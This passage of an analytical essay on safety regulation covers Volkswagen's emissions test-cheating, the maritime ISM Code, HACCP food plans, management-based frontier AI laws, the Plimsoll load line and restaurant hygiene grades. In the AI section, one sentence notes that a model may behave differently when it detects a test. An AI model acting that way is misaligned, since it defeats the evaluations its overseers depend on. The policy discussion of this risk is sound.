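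Higher losses under the ban would not show that owners had cut their crews, so that mechanism needs separate evidence. Sjostrom says only that such substitution may well have happened. Crew lists showing that timber ships took on more men after 1862 would support this explanation. Parliament restricted winter deck loads of timber again in 1876. The study gives good reason to doubt that the ban achieved what its supporters expected, but it is weaker evidence that the ban caused deaths.

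Anyone drafting a prescriptive rule should still consider substitution. It is most likely when the rule is expensive to obey and the owner can easily cut other precautions that inspectors do not check. A double hull is also expensive, but it at least stays in place whatever else the owner does.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

In principle, a performance standard avoids both problems. Firms can use any method, and if a risk moves from one part of the operation to another, it still shows up in the result. But the case for such standards is mostly theoretical. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, found little empirical research on their strengths and weaknesses, despite near-universal praise for them. In practice, the regulator also usually measures the result in a test, which may differ from ordinary use.

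American law limits how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit, because the gas irritates the lungs and helps form smog. To test a car, technicians run it on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect this test from signs such as steering wheel movement, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to forty times the legal limit.

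Volkswagen evaded the standard for seven years, according to The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, and it had a commercial reason to do so. AEI, an American think tank, explains that one common control traps nitrogen oxides and must burn them off by injecting diesel fuel that doesn't help move the car. This reduces fuel economy and engine performance. Buyers notice those losses, but they can't see nitrogen oxides.

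Outsiders discovered the problem by testing cars on the road instead of in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars in the United States, which it expected to be cleaner than European ones. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them through cities, over hills and along highways. Two were Volkswagens, which exceeded the limit by roughly five to thirty-five times, although both had passed in a California state laboratory. The group published the results in 2014. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pressed for an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the agencies threatened to withhold approval from its 2016 models. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese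 and Nash put the resulting judgment against the company at $14.7 billion.

In 1998, the EPA had sued the leading makers of heavy diesel truck engines over similar conduct, and they agreed to pay $83 million. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), the engines passed a laboratory test that averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. After some time on the road, their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive, which increased emissions.

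Averaging is itself a weakness. If a test has thirteen conditions and an average limit of 5 units, an engine that emits 3 units in twelve of them and 29 in the other averages exactly 5 and passes. If the high-emission condition is steady motorway driving, a long-distance truck will emit at that level for most of its running time.

Better designs exist for each of these weaknesses. A limit that applies separately to each test condition prevents good results in some from offsetting bad results in others. An inspector who varies the schedule without notice makes the test harder to recognise. Road tests of cars borrowed from ordinary owners are better still, because the test is then ordinary driving. *The mirage of performance based regulations*, a blog post by the compliance software company Nimonik, reports that the EPA adopted more varied test cycles, limits for each condition and portable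 monitors, and criticises the added complexity. Portable monitoring became routine for trucks, but the EPA still relied mainly on laboratory tests for passenger cars. Comparing a modest number of road tests of diesel cars with their laboratory results would probably have exposed Volkswagen years earlier.

Two road tests of the same car give different results because temperature, traffic and hills affect emissions. A manufacturer can reasonably object to a penalty that depends on these conditions. When the European Union introduced road tests for new models in 2017, it initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. A regulator can avoid some of these disputes by using road tests to look for suspicious gaps between road and laboratory results, then investigating those gaps in the laboratory.

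Volkswagen broke US law, which bans devices that defeat emissions controls. The harder cases are lawful ones, in which a manufacturer tunes an engine to do well at the speeds in the test and neglects other speeds. Critics of performance standards call this "teaching to the test". Defenders of the truck engine makers argued that the engines had met the EPA's standard on the EPA's own test.

A performance standard also works poorly when the result appears too late. New Zealand relied on performance-based building rules in the 1990s, and thousands of houses that inspectors had approved later leaked and rotted. For disasters that may happen once in a generation, the delay can be longer than a plant's life.

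### Plans for safer shipping

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. It had sailed with its bow doors open, and the seaman who should have closed them was asleep. Sharma (2025) reports in *Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation* that Britain told the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, that its preliminary investigation had found no fundamental fault in the ship's design. The fault lay largely in how the company ran its ships. The company's standing orders told officers to report problems before departure, and the captain was to assume the ship was ready if he heard nothing.

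British officials urged ferry owners to fit warning lights on the bridge, a sensible prescriptive response. But no list of devices would have covered every way a badly managed shipping company can endanger its passengers, so Britain proposed that companies write operating manuals and make a named person ashore responsible for safety.

The industry and many governments were doubtful. An association of tanker owners questioned whether any new rules were needed. The IMO committee declined to require a named person, because shipping companies differed so much that each should choose its own arrangements. (Coglianese and Lazer treat the same variety as a reason to prefer management-based rules.) In 1989 the IMO adopted non-binding guidelines. Two shipowners' associations had already given the IMO a voluntary code of good management in 1982, five years before the *Herald* sank.

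Over the next few years, support grew for mandatory rules and for audits to verify compliance. The result was the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which governments made binding through a 1994 amendment to the main treaty on safety at sea. It took effect for passenger ships and tankers in 1998. Under the Code, a company must assess the risks to its ships, write procedures for normal work and emergencies, investigate accidents and audit itself. It must also name a person ashore, as Britain had wanted, and give that person direct access to top management. Auditors examine the company's office and each of its ships, and a ship needs a valid certificate to trade.

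An auditor can establish that a procedure exists, that the crew can explain it and that someone has signed the records, but will find it much harder to establish that the crew followed it on a wet night with nobody watching. Hale and colleagues note that linking a mandatory safety management system to accident rates is also very difficult. Shipping has become much safer since the 1980s, but better navigation equipment and newer ships could account for a good part of the improvement.

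### How a plan stays on paper

American food plants provide better evidence of what happens when firms write their own plans. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a firm lists what could contaminate its food at each stage, identifies the stages where it can control the danger, and sets limits there. A plant might decide to cook meat to a certain temperature, record that temperature, and destroy any batch that falls short. Coglianese and Lazer report that in 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of these, the firm's hazard analysis was incomplete.

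These plants had government inspectors on site all the time. But the inspectors had spent their careers inspecting carcasses by sight and smell. They could judge whether a plant followed its plan, but lacked the expertise in microbes to evaluate the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The 47 plants made up less than 1% of the total and may not have been typical, but a violation rate of 94% is hard to explain by bad luck in choosing them.

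The Food and Drug Administration gave fish processors less attention, visiting once a year and checking one product line. About half the time, that line was not running, so the inspector could review only the company's paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors still had plans that did not comply with it.

A plan can exist only on paper even when nobody is dishonest. A manager may buy a template from a consultant and file it, or a busy worker may fill in a week's temperature readings on Friday. Firms may also have a less obvious incentive to avoid looking for hazards, which Coglianese and Lazer explain with a simple model. Suppose a firm believes that studying its processes has a 10% chance of revealing a change worth $1 million to it. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now suppose the study also has a 10%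 chance of revealing a hazard that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix. The expected value of the study falls to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not do it.

A law that enforces only what a company discovers and writes down therefore rewards it for discovering little. The remedy is to require good planning as well as following the plan. Regulators can list what a plan must contain, approve it before it takes effect (as Canada did for fish processors) or send auditors who understand the hazard. But each detail the regulator adds removes some of the flexibility that justified the approach.

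The evidence on whether planning rules work is inconclusive. After meat plants adopted HACCP, Salmonella in their products fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product, but regulators introduced limits on Salmonella along with the planning rule, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Claims for damage in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA did not require chemical safety plans until 1992. Massachusetts required firms to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. About 80% of the firms in a survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, and releases of toxic chemicals fell faster than the national average. But releases also fell faster than average in many nearby states that had no such law.

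Researchers sympathetic to these rules differ on how much to rely on them. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) cite studies that credit planning laws with less toxic air pollution and safer fruit juice. In the earlier *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash thought the gains were too small and unreliable to make such strategies the main means of environmental protection. On this evidence, planning rules probably do some good, especially when combined with a measured limit.

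### Why AI laws require plans

Most of the new laws on frontier AI are management-based. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require large developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a "continuous iterative process" of risk management. None of them sets an overall level of safety that a frontier model must reach, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

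Coglianese and Crum argue for this approach. One general-purpose model can write code, advise patients and draft letters, and each use carries its own risks. Developers change their models quickly and know far more about them than officials do. Prescriptive rules are therefore likely to miss the harms they are meant to prevent. For example, a ban on using race as an input may not prevent discrimination if the model can infer similar information from postal codes. Performance tests suit narrow products better than general-purpose models. A regulator could reasonably hold an AI-assisted braking system to the same test as any other brakes, but it cannot list every harmful output of a chatbot, let alone test for them all. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so good results may not predict how it will behave in use.

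Critics object that this lets firms write their own standard. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* criticises proposals to let AI companies define their own reasonable limits, and argues that the same approach to social media led to invasions of privacy and the spread of misinformation. A compulsory framework is better than a voluntary one because a regulator can punish a developer that has no framework or ignores its own. But if the law does not say how much risk is too much, a developer can set a lax threshold and still comply, as British shipowners could when the law of 1876 let them decide where to paint their load lines. Two companies could then both obey the law while accepting very different risks of catastrophe.

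The incentive in Coglianese and Lazer's model applies here too. If a company's main legal risk is breaking a published promise, its lawyers will advise it to promise little and use words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". A developer that commits to specific tests and stopping points takes on more legal risk than a rival with vaguer commitments. Coglianese and Crum accept that companies may merely "go through the motions", and they want regulators or outside auditors to examine the plans and the information behind them.

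Legislators could also add narrow requirements where a remedy is already clear. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a rule might require chatbots to refer users who ask about self-harm to a crisis line, which an inspector could check in minutes. For the most severe risks, few remedies are clear enough yet to put in such a rule. Requiring plans is the reasonable choice for now, provided that the regulator has staff who can tell a good plan from a bad one and the power to reject bad ones.

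## The ship load line, 1870 to 1910

From 1875, the owner of a British merchant ship generally had to paint a load line on its hull to mark its safety limit, but he could put the line wherever he liked. In 1890, Parliament required owners to place it according to official tables. The mark was nearly the same under both laws, a disc twelve inches across with a horizontal line through it. The case therefore shows how much a visible mark can do by itself and how much depends on the rule for placing it.

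### Why owners overloaded

A ship's freeboard is the height of its deck above the water. If it is too small, waves break across the deck, carry away the hatch covers and fill the hold. From 1835 Lloyd's Register, a society that inspects and grades ships, recommended three inches of freeboard for every foot of depth in the hold, but many owners ignored this, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What is the Plimsoll line?*. In an 1874 debate recorded in Hansard's *Bill 11 Second Reading*, Samuel Plimsoll described a ship with a hold 19 feet 9 inches deep and a freeboard of 1 foot 6 inches. Lloyd's Register would have recommended nearly five feet.

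Each extra ton of cargo earned money, and insurance often protected the owner if the ship sank. Glover (2020) explains in *Samuel Plimsoll and the 1880 Carriage of Grain Legislation* that an owner could insure his ship for more than it was worth, and insure his lost profits too. If a ship worth £10,000 carried £12,000 of insurance, its loss left him £2,000 better off. Few owners probably wanted their ships to sink, but even ordinary insurance gave them less reason to limit the load. In 1836 a parliamentary committee named excessive insurance as a cause of losses, but Parliament did not legislate on it until 1906.

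The crew bore the danger and had little power to refuse it. A sailor who refused to sail could go to prison unless he showed that the ship was unseaworthy, and 281 did so in 1871 and 420 in 1872.

### Plimsoll and his opponents

Plimsoll, a coal merchant and Liberal MP for Derby, took up the subject in 1870 after meeting James Hall, a Newcastle merchant already campaigning against overloading. His book *Our Seamen*, published in January 1873, blamed losses at sea on rotten ships, corrupt owners and unsafe loading. It caused such an outcry that the government announced a Royal Commission on Unseaworthy Ships two months later.

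Plimsoll was careless with facts. He told the Commission that only three official inquiries into lost ships had been held in 1869, but there had been 37. John Glover, a London shipowner, pointed out that by Plimsoll's own account comparatively new ships sank at a higher rate than old ones, which did not support the idea that rotten hulls were a main cause.

The owners had serious objections to the line itself. A depth that is safe in summer may be reckless in winter, and a strong hull can safely carry more than a weak one. A fixed line might even reward weak construction. Suppose two ships of the same shape each weigh 2,000 tons in total when loaded to the line. If one hull weighs 800 tons and the other 600, the flimsier ship can carry 200 tons more cargo. Owners also said they would lose trade to foreign ships, or have to register their own abroad. Those with small coastal vessels told the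 Commission that a fixed line would send them to the workhouse.

The Commission was largely persuaded. Lifeboat Magazine's *The Unseaworthy Ships' Commission* reports that in September 1873 the commissioners said they could not recommend a fixed line based on the proportion of freeboard to depth of hold. Their objection to that formula was sensible, because a single ratio treats strong and weak ships alike. It did not rule out every possible line, and they reserved their opinion on other methods. Their final report, in July 1874, still recommended no line. According to The Spectator, they instead wanted owners to face unlimited liability for deaths and damage caused by an unseaworthy ship, unless the owners could prove they had used all reasonable means to make it safe.

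### Three votes short

Plimsoll brought a bill to the Commons in June 1874, without waiting for the final report. It would have required the Board of Trade to survey every ship that no approved society had inspected. It would also have restricted deck cargo in winter and required a broad white load line on each ship's side. The Commons rejected it by 173 votes to 170.

Opponents argued that the government already had enough power. Since 1873 the Board of Trade had been able to detain unsafe ships. It had stopped 264 and reached a decision on 247, finding only 13 fit to sail. Plimsoll thought this showed how bad the merchant fleet was, while Lord Eslington, who had sat on the Commission, thought it showed that the existing law worked. The figures are weak evidence for either view. The Board stopped ships it already suspected, so the 95% failure rate shows little about the rest of the fleet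 or about how many dangerous ships the Board missed.

The close vote forced the government to introduce its own shipping bill, but it dropped the bill in July 1875 as the session neared its end. Plimsoll furiously shook his fist in the face of the Prime Minister, Benjamin Disraeli. The Commons was aghast, but the public sided with Plimsoll. Later that month the government introduced a temporary bill, which became law on 13 August.

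### The owner's line

The load line in the temporary act came from Charles Norwood, a shipowner and MP who had sued Plimsoll over *Our Seamen* and lost. Norwood opposed an official limit and proposed that each owner mark the depth to which he meant to load the ship. Edward Reed, a naval architect who sided with Plimsoll, accepted this as a compromise because he saw no hope of agreement on an official line so late in the session.

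Hansard records that Reed defended the compromise by arguing that publicity would do much to curb overloading. An owner would have to declare his intended depth to the authorities, so they would know which ships to watch. Sailors could check the mark before signing on, and an owner who habitually overloaded would face disapproval from people in his own port. Reed also thought that many owners did not know how dangerous their loading was.

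Each of these uses depended on knowing how deeply the ship could safely be loaded, and the act set no standard for this. The disc showed only the depth to which the owner "intends to load the ship for that voyage". He could paint it just below the deck, load the ship until the water reached it, and still obey the load-line clause. The Board of Trade could detain the ship as dangerously overloaded, but it would have to make that case with evidence other than the mark.

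MPs did close a smaller loophole in the government's draft, which would have let an owner or his agent move the line in a foreign port before taking on cargo there. One shipowner wrote that such a line would be "worse than a sham", and the Commons struck out the provision (Hansard, 5 August). An owner who failed to mark his ship, or anyone who tampered with the mark, could be fined up to £100.

The Merchant Shipping Act of 1876 made the owner's line permanent, apparently with Plimsoll's support, though he later changed his mind. Many contemporaries derided the line, in Glover's words, as "a farce and a delusion". Thomas Farrer, the senior official at the Board of Trade, told a Commons committee in 1880 that he had never liked it and thought it should go.

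Popular histories say that owners mocked the law by painting the line on the funnel. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that some "apparently" did. The Australian National Maritime Museum's *Samuel Plimsoll* says several owners did, in a sentence nearly identical to one on The Victorian Web, while Nautilus Federation's *Plimsoll draws the line* attributes the act to one defiant master. None of these sources names a ship or a witness. The 1876 Act required the mark on each side of the ship, amidships, so a line on the funnel alone would have been illegal. An owner could legally overload a ship by placing the disc high on the hull. The funnel story may have begun as a joke about the act, and it is poor evidence of how owners behaved.

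### Fixing the position

Lloyd's Register eventually used better data to answer the objection that no single line could suit every ship. Its surveyors gathered information on the strength and construction of vessels, and their colleague Martell used it to draw up freeboard tables for every type of vessel, which he submitted in January 1882. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Plimsoll Line*, the society modified the tables after discussions with shipowners and builders.

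In late 1883 Joseph Chamberlain, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade, appointed a committee of experts under Reed. Its unanimous report of August 1885 contained tables for various types of ship. These followed the Lloyd's tables with some changes, according to an account held by Maritime History of the Great Lakes.

At first, the Board of Trade encouraged owners to use the tables but did not require it. It announced that its officers would not detain a cargo ship for overloading if the ship carried a load line set by the tables and kept to it, according to a notice in NZETC, a collection of New Zealand texts. The assurance was valuable to owners because a detained ship earned nothing. The Act of 1890 then made the tables compulsory, even for ships that Lloyd's Register had already marked.

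The change appears in the wording of the *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894* (Irish Statute Book), which restated the rule. The disc now showed the greatest depth in salt water "to which it shall be lawful to load the ship", instead of the depth the owner intended.

Foreign competition took longer to deal with. The 1876 Act let the Board of Trade detain foreign ships that overloaded in British ports, but those ships did not need a load line. In 1906, the law extended the load line requirement to foreign ships visiting Britain, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Samuel Plimsoll and ship safety*. The Board also revised the tables that year to let British ships load more deeply.

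### How much was Plimsoll's doing?

Glover argues that other people did most of the hard work, and that Plimsoll drew attention to a real problem but understood little of it. Seven years before Reed's committee found a solution, Plimsoll had told his constituents that his "special work" was done. Nicolette Jones's biography, *The Plimsoll Sensation*, gives him far more credit. A review of the book, *The sailor's friend who made ships safe* (Gruner, 2006), describes a campaigner who took on owners indifferent to drowned crews. Glover has a family connection to the dispute, since his great-grandfather's brother was John Glover, the shipowner who attacked *Our Seamen*. But the Royal Commission also complained of Plimsoll's errors.

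Glover's best evidence comes from Plimsoll's next campaign, in 1880, against carrying loose grain. Plimsoll believed that loose grain shifted in rough seas and capsized ships, and he wanted all grain bagged when it made up more than a third of the cargo. Expert witnesses told a Commons committee that the main problem was ships carrying too much weight too high up. Bagged grain takes up 15 to 18% more room, so filling the hold with bags would have raised the weight further. Parliament settled for requiring a quarter of the grain to be bagged on the Atlantic and Bay of Biscay routes, which was close to existing practice at Montreal.

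Plimsoll could not have produced the load line tables either, but expert advice had been available since 1835 and owners had been free to ignore it. By Glover's own account, the bill that lost by three votes forced the government to act, and the uproar of 1875 produced a law within weeks. Chamberlain, who appointed Reed's committee, had chaired a rally for Plimsoll in Birmingham. Glover accepts that nobody can say when Parliament would otherwise have dealt with overloading. The experts seem to deserve credit for a line that worked, and Plimsoll for much of the pressure that made it compulsory.

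### How the finished system worked

An owner applied to the Board of Trade or to an approved society such as Lloyd's Register, which used the tables to work out the ship's freeboard. According to a question in Hansard (1913), Reed's committee had advised involving people with practical knowledge of shipping rather than leaving this to officials alone. The owner received a certificate only after a check that the marks were in the right place and cut permanently into the hull. He then had to keep it framed on board.

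The safe depth also depended on the voyage. The tables set a separate freeboard for the North Atlantic in winter, when storms are worst. Ships also need an allowance for fresh water, which is about 2.5% less dense than salt water, so they float deeper in it. A box-shaped ship that sits 20 feet deep at sea will sit about six inches deeper in a river. If it loads to its salt-water line in the river, it will rise on reaching the sea and leave some of its capacity unused. Modern ships therefore have a set of lines, with summer as the base and others for winter, the tropics and fresh water.

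A docker, a sailor or a rival owner could see whether the water covered the line without knowing anything about the tables. But the line showed only how deep the ship sat. Courts of inquiry found that the steamers *Tiara* and *Emblehope* sank in November 1879 because their centres of gravity were too high, which even a perfectly placed load line would not have shown.

Enforcement depended on the power to keep an overloaded ship in port. Customs officers could refuse to let a ship leave if its certificate was out of date, and the Board of Trade could detain it for a survey. Lifeboat Magazine's *The Merchant Shipping Act, 1876* sets out the procedure. The owner had seven days after receiving the surveyor's report to appeal to a court of a judge and two technical assessors, which could hold the ship only if the judge and at least one assessor agreed. The Board compensated the owner if the detention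 proved unjustified; otherwise, he paid for the survey.

Those terms gave officials good reason to be cautious. While owners chose where to put the line, officials had to show that a ship's depth was dangerous, which experts could dispute. Once the tables were law, they could point to a submerged disc. Sailors' position also improved over time, and by 1929 a newspaper in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, reported that a crew could refuse to sail if the line was under water.

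### Could a certificate protect a careless owner?

One of the strongest objections to Plimsoll's bill was that it would protect the owners it was aimed at. Eslington warned in 1874 that if a negligent owner's ship sank, he could "shield himself" in court behind a government certificate that it was fit to sail. Norwood argued similarly in 1876 that an owner could half-heartedly follow Plimsoll's detailed rules for stowing grain and escape responsibility.

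Plimsoll replied that owners had little responsibility to lose. Sending an unseaworthy ship to sea was already a crime, but the authorities hardly ever prosecuted it, and nobody had attempted to before 1873. The two owners who then went to prison were poor men from Belfast, and Plimsoll doubted that the Board of Trade would have dared to prosecute large shipowners.

Eslington was still partly right. The Board's promise to leave alone any ship that kept to the tables did protect owners in the way he described, but only over overloading, so it was no excuse for a rotten hull. A certificate of general seaworthiness, which Plimsoll also wanted, would have protected them over far more. Parliament could limit the problem by treating the line as a minimum and keeping a wider duty alongside it. The 1876 Act already made it an offence to send a dangerously unseaworthy ship to sea, and it wrote into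 every sailor's contract a duty on the owner to use all reasonable means to keep the ship safe.

### Did the line save lives?

Ministers claimed success almost at once. In March 1876 Charles Adderley, who was in charge of the Board of Trade, compared steamer losses in the Bay of Biscay from November to February in two winters. Six steamers sank and 175 people died in the first winter, before the owner's line came into use, while two sank and 26 died in the second. Adderley told the Commons that the line had "materially contributed" to the drop, according to Hansard.

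Eight losses are too few to show that the load line reduced the risk. If the risk had been the same in both winters, the losses would still have split at least as unevenly as six to two about 29% of the time. Counting deaths adds little evidence, because everyone on one ship may drown together. One winter may also have been stormier than the other. Besides changing the load line rules, the law of 1875 had given the Board of Trade greater powers to detain ships and regulated the stowage of grain.

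Ship losses could swing widely without a load line. Plimsoll told the Commons that insurers had posted 109 ships as missing in the first five months of 1873, but only 47 in the same months of 1874. He credited the drop to the detention law of 1873.

The comparison from 1906 is larger but no easier to interpret. That March, David Lloyd George, then head of the Board of Trade, changed the tables to let ships sit deeper in the water. Five years later Sydney Buxton, one of his successors, gave MPs the results (Hansard, 1911).

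| | 1903–1906 | 1907–1910 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels lost | 201 | 144 | down 28% |
| Seamen washed overboard and drowned | 257 | 163 | down 37% |

The fall in deaths in this table is more likely due to better ships than to deeper loading, though by Adderley's reasoning the table would show that deeper loading saves lives. Buxton said in Hansard (1913) that the Board had changed the tables mainly because of new types of vessel and better construction. Those improvements could have reduced losses wherever the line was set, and might have reduced them further if it had not moved. The figures are also not adjusted for the number of voyages or the weather, and the "before" period includes more than nine months after the change.

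Critics used different figures. Edward Noble, whose 1913 attack appears in Papers Past's *The Death Ships*, said the change had given owners nearly a million tons of extra capacity without any new ships. He blamed foreign competition. By his count, 200 more people died in missing and foundered ships in 1908–1911 than in 1902–1905. He conceded that fewer ships had been lost, though their total tonnage was greater. Both sides' figures could be correct, because larger ships often carry more people. Noble also admitted that no two years at sea were alike, which undermines his comparison as much as Buxton's.

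The critics had better evidence from individual wrecks. One court of inquiry found that too little freeboard was the main cause of a loss. Another blamed something else but called the freeboard under the new tables dangerously small, according to Maritime History of the Great Lakes. A single wreck can show that a ship was too deep in the water, but not whether the new tables raised the fleet's death rate. In 1913 the government set up a committee to consider whether the tables needed another revision.

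The most promising contemporary evidence came from ships that carried government stores to India. For twenty years, surveyors had checked these ships, limited their loading with a freeboard rule and banned deck cargo, and the Royal Commission heard that they made the voyage in almost perfect safety. But the precautions were applied together, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much the freeboard rule contributed. An MP also pointed out that the ships came home without the same restrictions. Comparing losses on the outward and return voyages might have helped, after allowing for differences in weather and cargo.

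The Act of 1890 offered a better opportunity to test the load line's effect. Some ships already carried a line that matched the freeboard tables, while others had to load less deeply for the first time. If the line saved lives, losses per voyage should have fallen more among the ships that had to load less deeply than among similar ships that already complied, over the same years.

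## Labels, grades and certification marks

Lawmakers have used visible markers like the load line to show outsiders whether firms in other industries are meeting a rule. Examples include hygiene grades in restaurant windows, the CE mark on European products and the notices New York City requires from employers who use hiring software.

A mark can change a firm's behaviour if it meets five conditions. It has to track the hazard, so that a better mark means less danger. Someone other than the firm has to set it. It has to be hard to fake, and the product has to be hard to change after it is marked. People have to see the mark when they make a decision, and they have to be able to refuse the product or report the firm. The load line met all five conditions for overloading once official tables fixed its position. When owners placed the line themselves, it failed the condition that someone other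 than the firm set it.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grade in the window. From January 1998, inspectors issued an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 received a card showing their numerical score.

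Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants' inspection scores, sales and hospital admissions before and after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards. The average inspection score rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 at the end of 1998, but in July 1997 the county had stopped counting the inspector's overall impression, which by itself added about eight points. Jin and Leslie credited the cards with 4.4 points where display was compulsory and 3.3 points where it was voluntary, in cities that had not yet adopted the rule.

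Customers responded to the cards. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. When restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For a restaurant with average sales, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year. Inspection alone had given owners much less reason to improve. According to the magazine Choices, inspectors could not punish a restaurant that scored above 60, and before the cards, only a quarter of restaurants would have earned an A.

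Inspectors may overlook faults when they know that a B will cost the owner thousands of dollars, so higher scores do not prove that kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore examined hospital admissions. In 1998, admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. They estimated that the grade cards reduced these admissions by about 20%, using a statistical model that also included other digestive disorders as a comparison.

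*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) counted nearly thirty jurisdictions that had since adopted grading, and found that people had cited the illness result in 61% of the debates identified.

### The salmonella outbreak

Ho and colleagues had believed the result themselves. While designing a randomised trial of grading around Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much from year to year that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect reliably. To find out why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles, they re-examined the evidence from there, collecting hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and data on the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report.

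The longer records showed that Southern California had had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from a single ranch. The outbreak peaked around 1994 and was still subsiding when grading began. Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants, yet its salmonella rate followed almost the same path.

| Year | Los Angeles, cases per 100,000 people | Orange County, cases per 100,000 people |
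|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak largely missed. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other Southern Californian counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found a similar "effect" there. They then compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected the model's faulty assumption that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. The estimated effect of compulsory grades fell to zero. The margin of error was roughly 20% in either direction, so the grades may have had a benefit too small to detect.

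In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie accepted that the drop in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that grading might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. It is also hard to see why a spillover would reduce salmonella more in Orange County than in Los Angeles.

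Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. The revenue result is good evidence that diners respond to grades. The score result is weaker, because every restaurant in the county received a card at its next inspection, leaving no ungraded group for comparison over the whole period. Without the hospital figures, lenient scoring could also explain part of the rise. The Los Angeles evidence therefore shows that grade cards can give owners a financial reason to seek better grades, but not that fewer people fell ill.

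### When the grade is unreliable

Using outside inspectors to set grades is not enough if they disagree or become lenient. If almost every restaurant has an A, the grades cannot help anyone choose. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary, he found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

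Inconsistent inspectors can mislead diners even if they are accurate on average. Suppose an A requires a score of 90, and one restaurant deserves a 91 while another deserves an 88. If inspectors' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, the better restaurant would miss an A about 42% of the time, and the worse one would get an A about 34% of the time.

The score may also be a poor measure of the hazard. In Los Angeles, food at the wrong temperature cost five points, evidence of cockroaches three and an unclean toilet two. A restaurant whose only fault was food at a dangerous temperature would score 95 and display an A, but one with six minor two-point faults would get a B. Leslie saw a similar problem in other industries, telling the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that graded health insurers might change their behaviour to suit criteria that were not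 ideal.

Where people see the grade matters as well. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports a project with Yelp, a review site, that showed San Francisco's hygiene scores to people choosing a restaurant online. This reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A pop-up-style warning on the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to earn another. These figures measure intentions rather than actual purchases, but the city already had the scores, and customers used them once they appeared where people were choosing a restaurant.

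### The CE mark

A manufacturer puts the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets the European Union's requirements for that type of product. For most products, no outside body has to confirm this. A company that makes electric kettles tests its own design, assembles a technical file, signs a declaration and prints the mark. National authorities may check the product once it is on sale.

For riskier products, such as pacemakers, the manufacturer must hire a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to assess such products. A wheelchair maker may declare its own conformity. Some products need outside assessment only in certain cases. A toymaker, for example, can assess its own toy if it follows European standards that cover all the relevant risks, but otherwise needs an outside examination.

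The CE mark may be based on either a firm's own declaration or an outside assessment. If a notified body checks production, its four-digit number appears beside the mark, but few shoppers know what the number means. The mark is mainly useful to customs officers and market inspectors, who can ask for the supporting file.

### The PIP breast implants

Even after an outside assessment, the product sold can differ from the approved design. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that PIP paid, had approved PIP's quality system and later its design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel. PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone.

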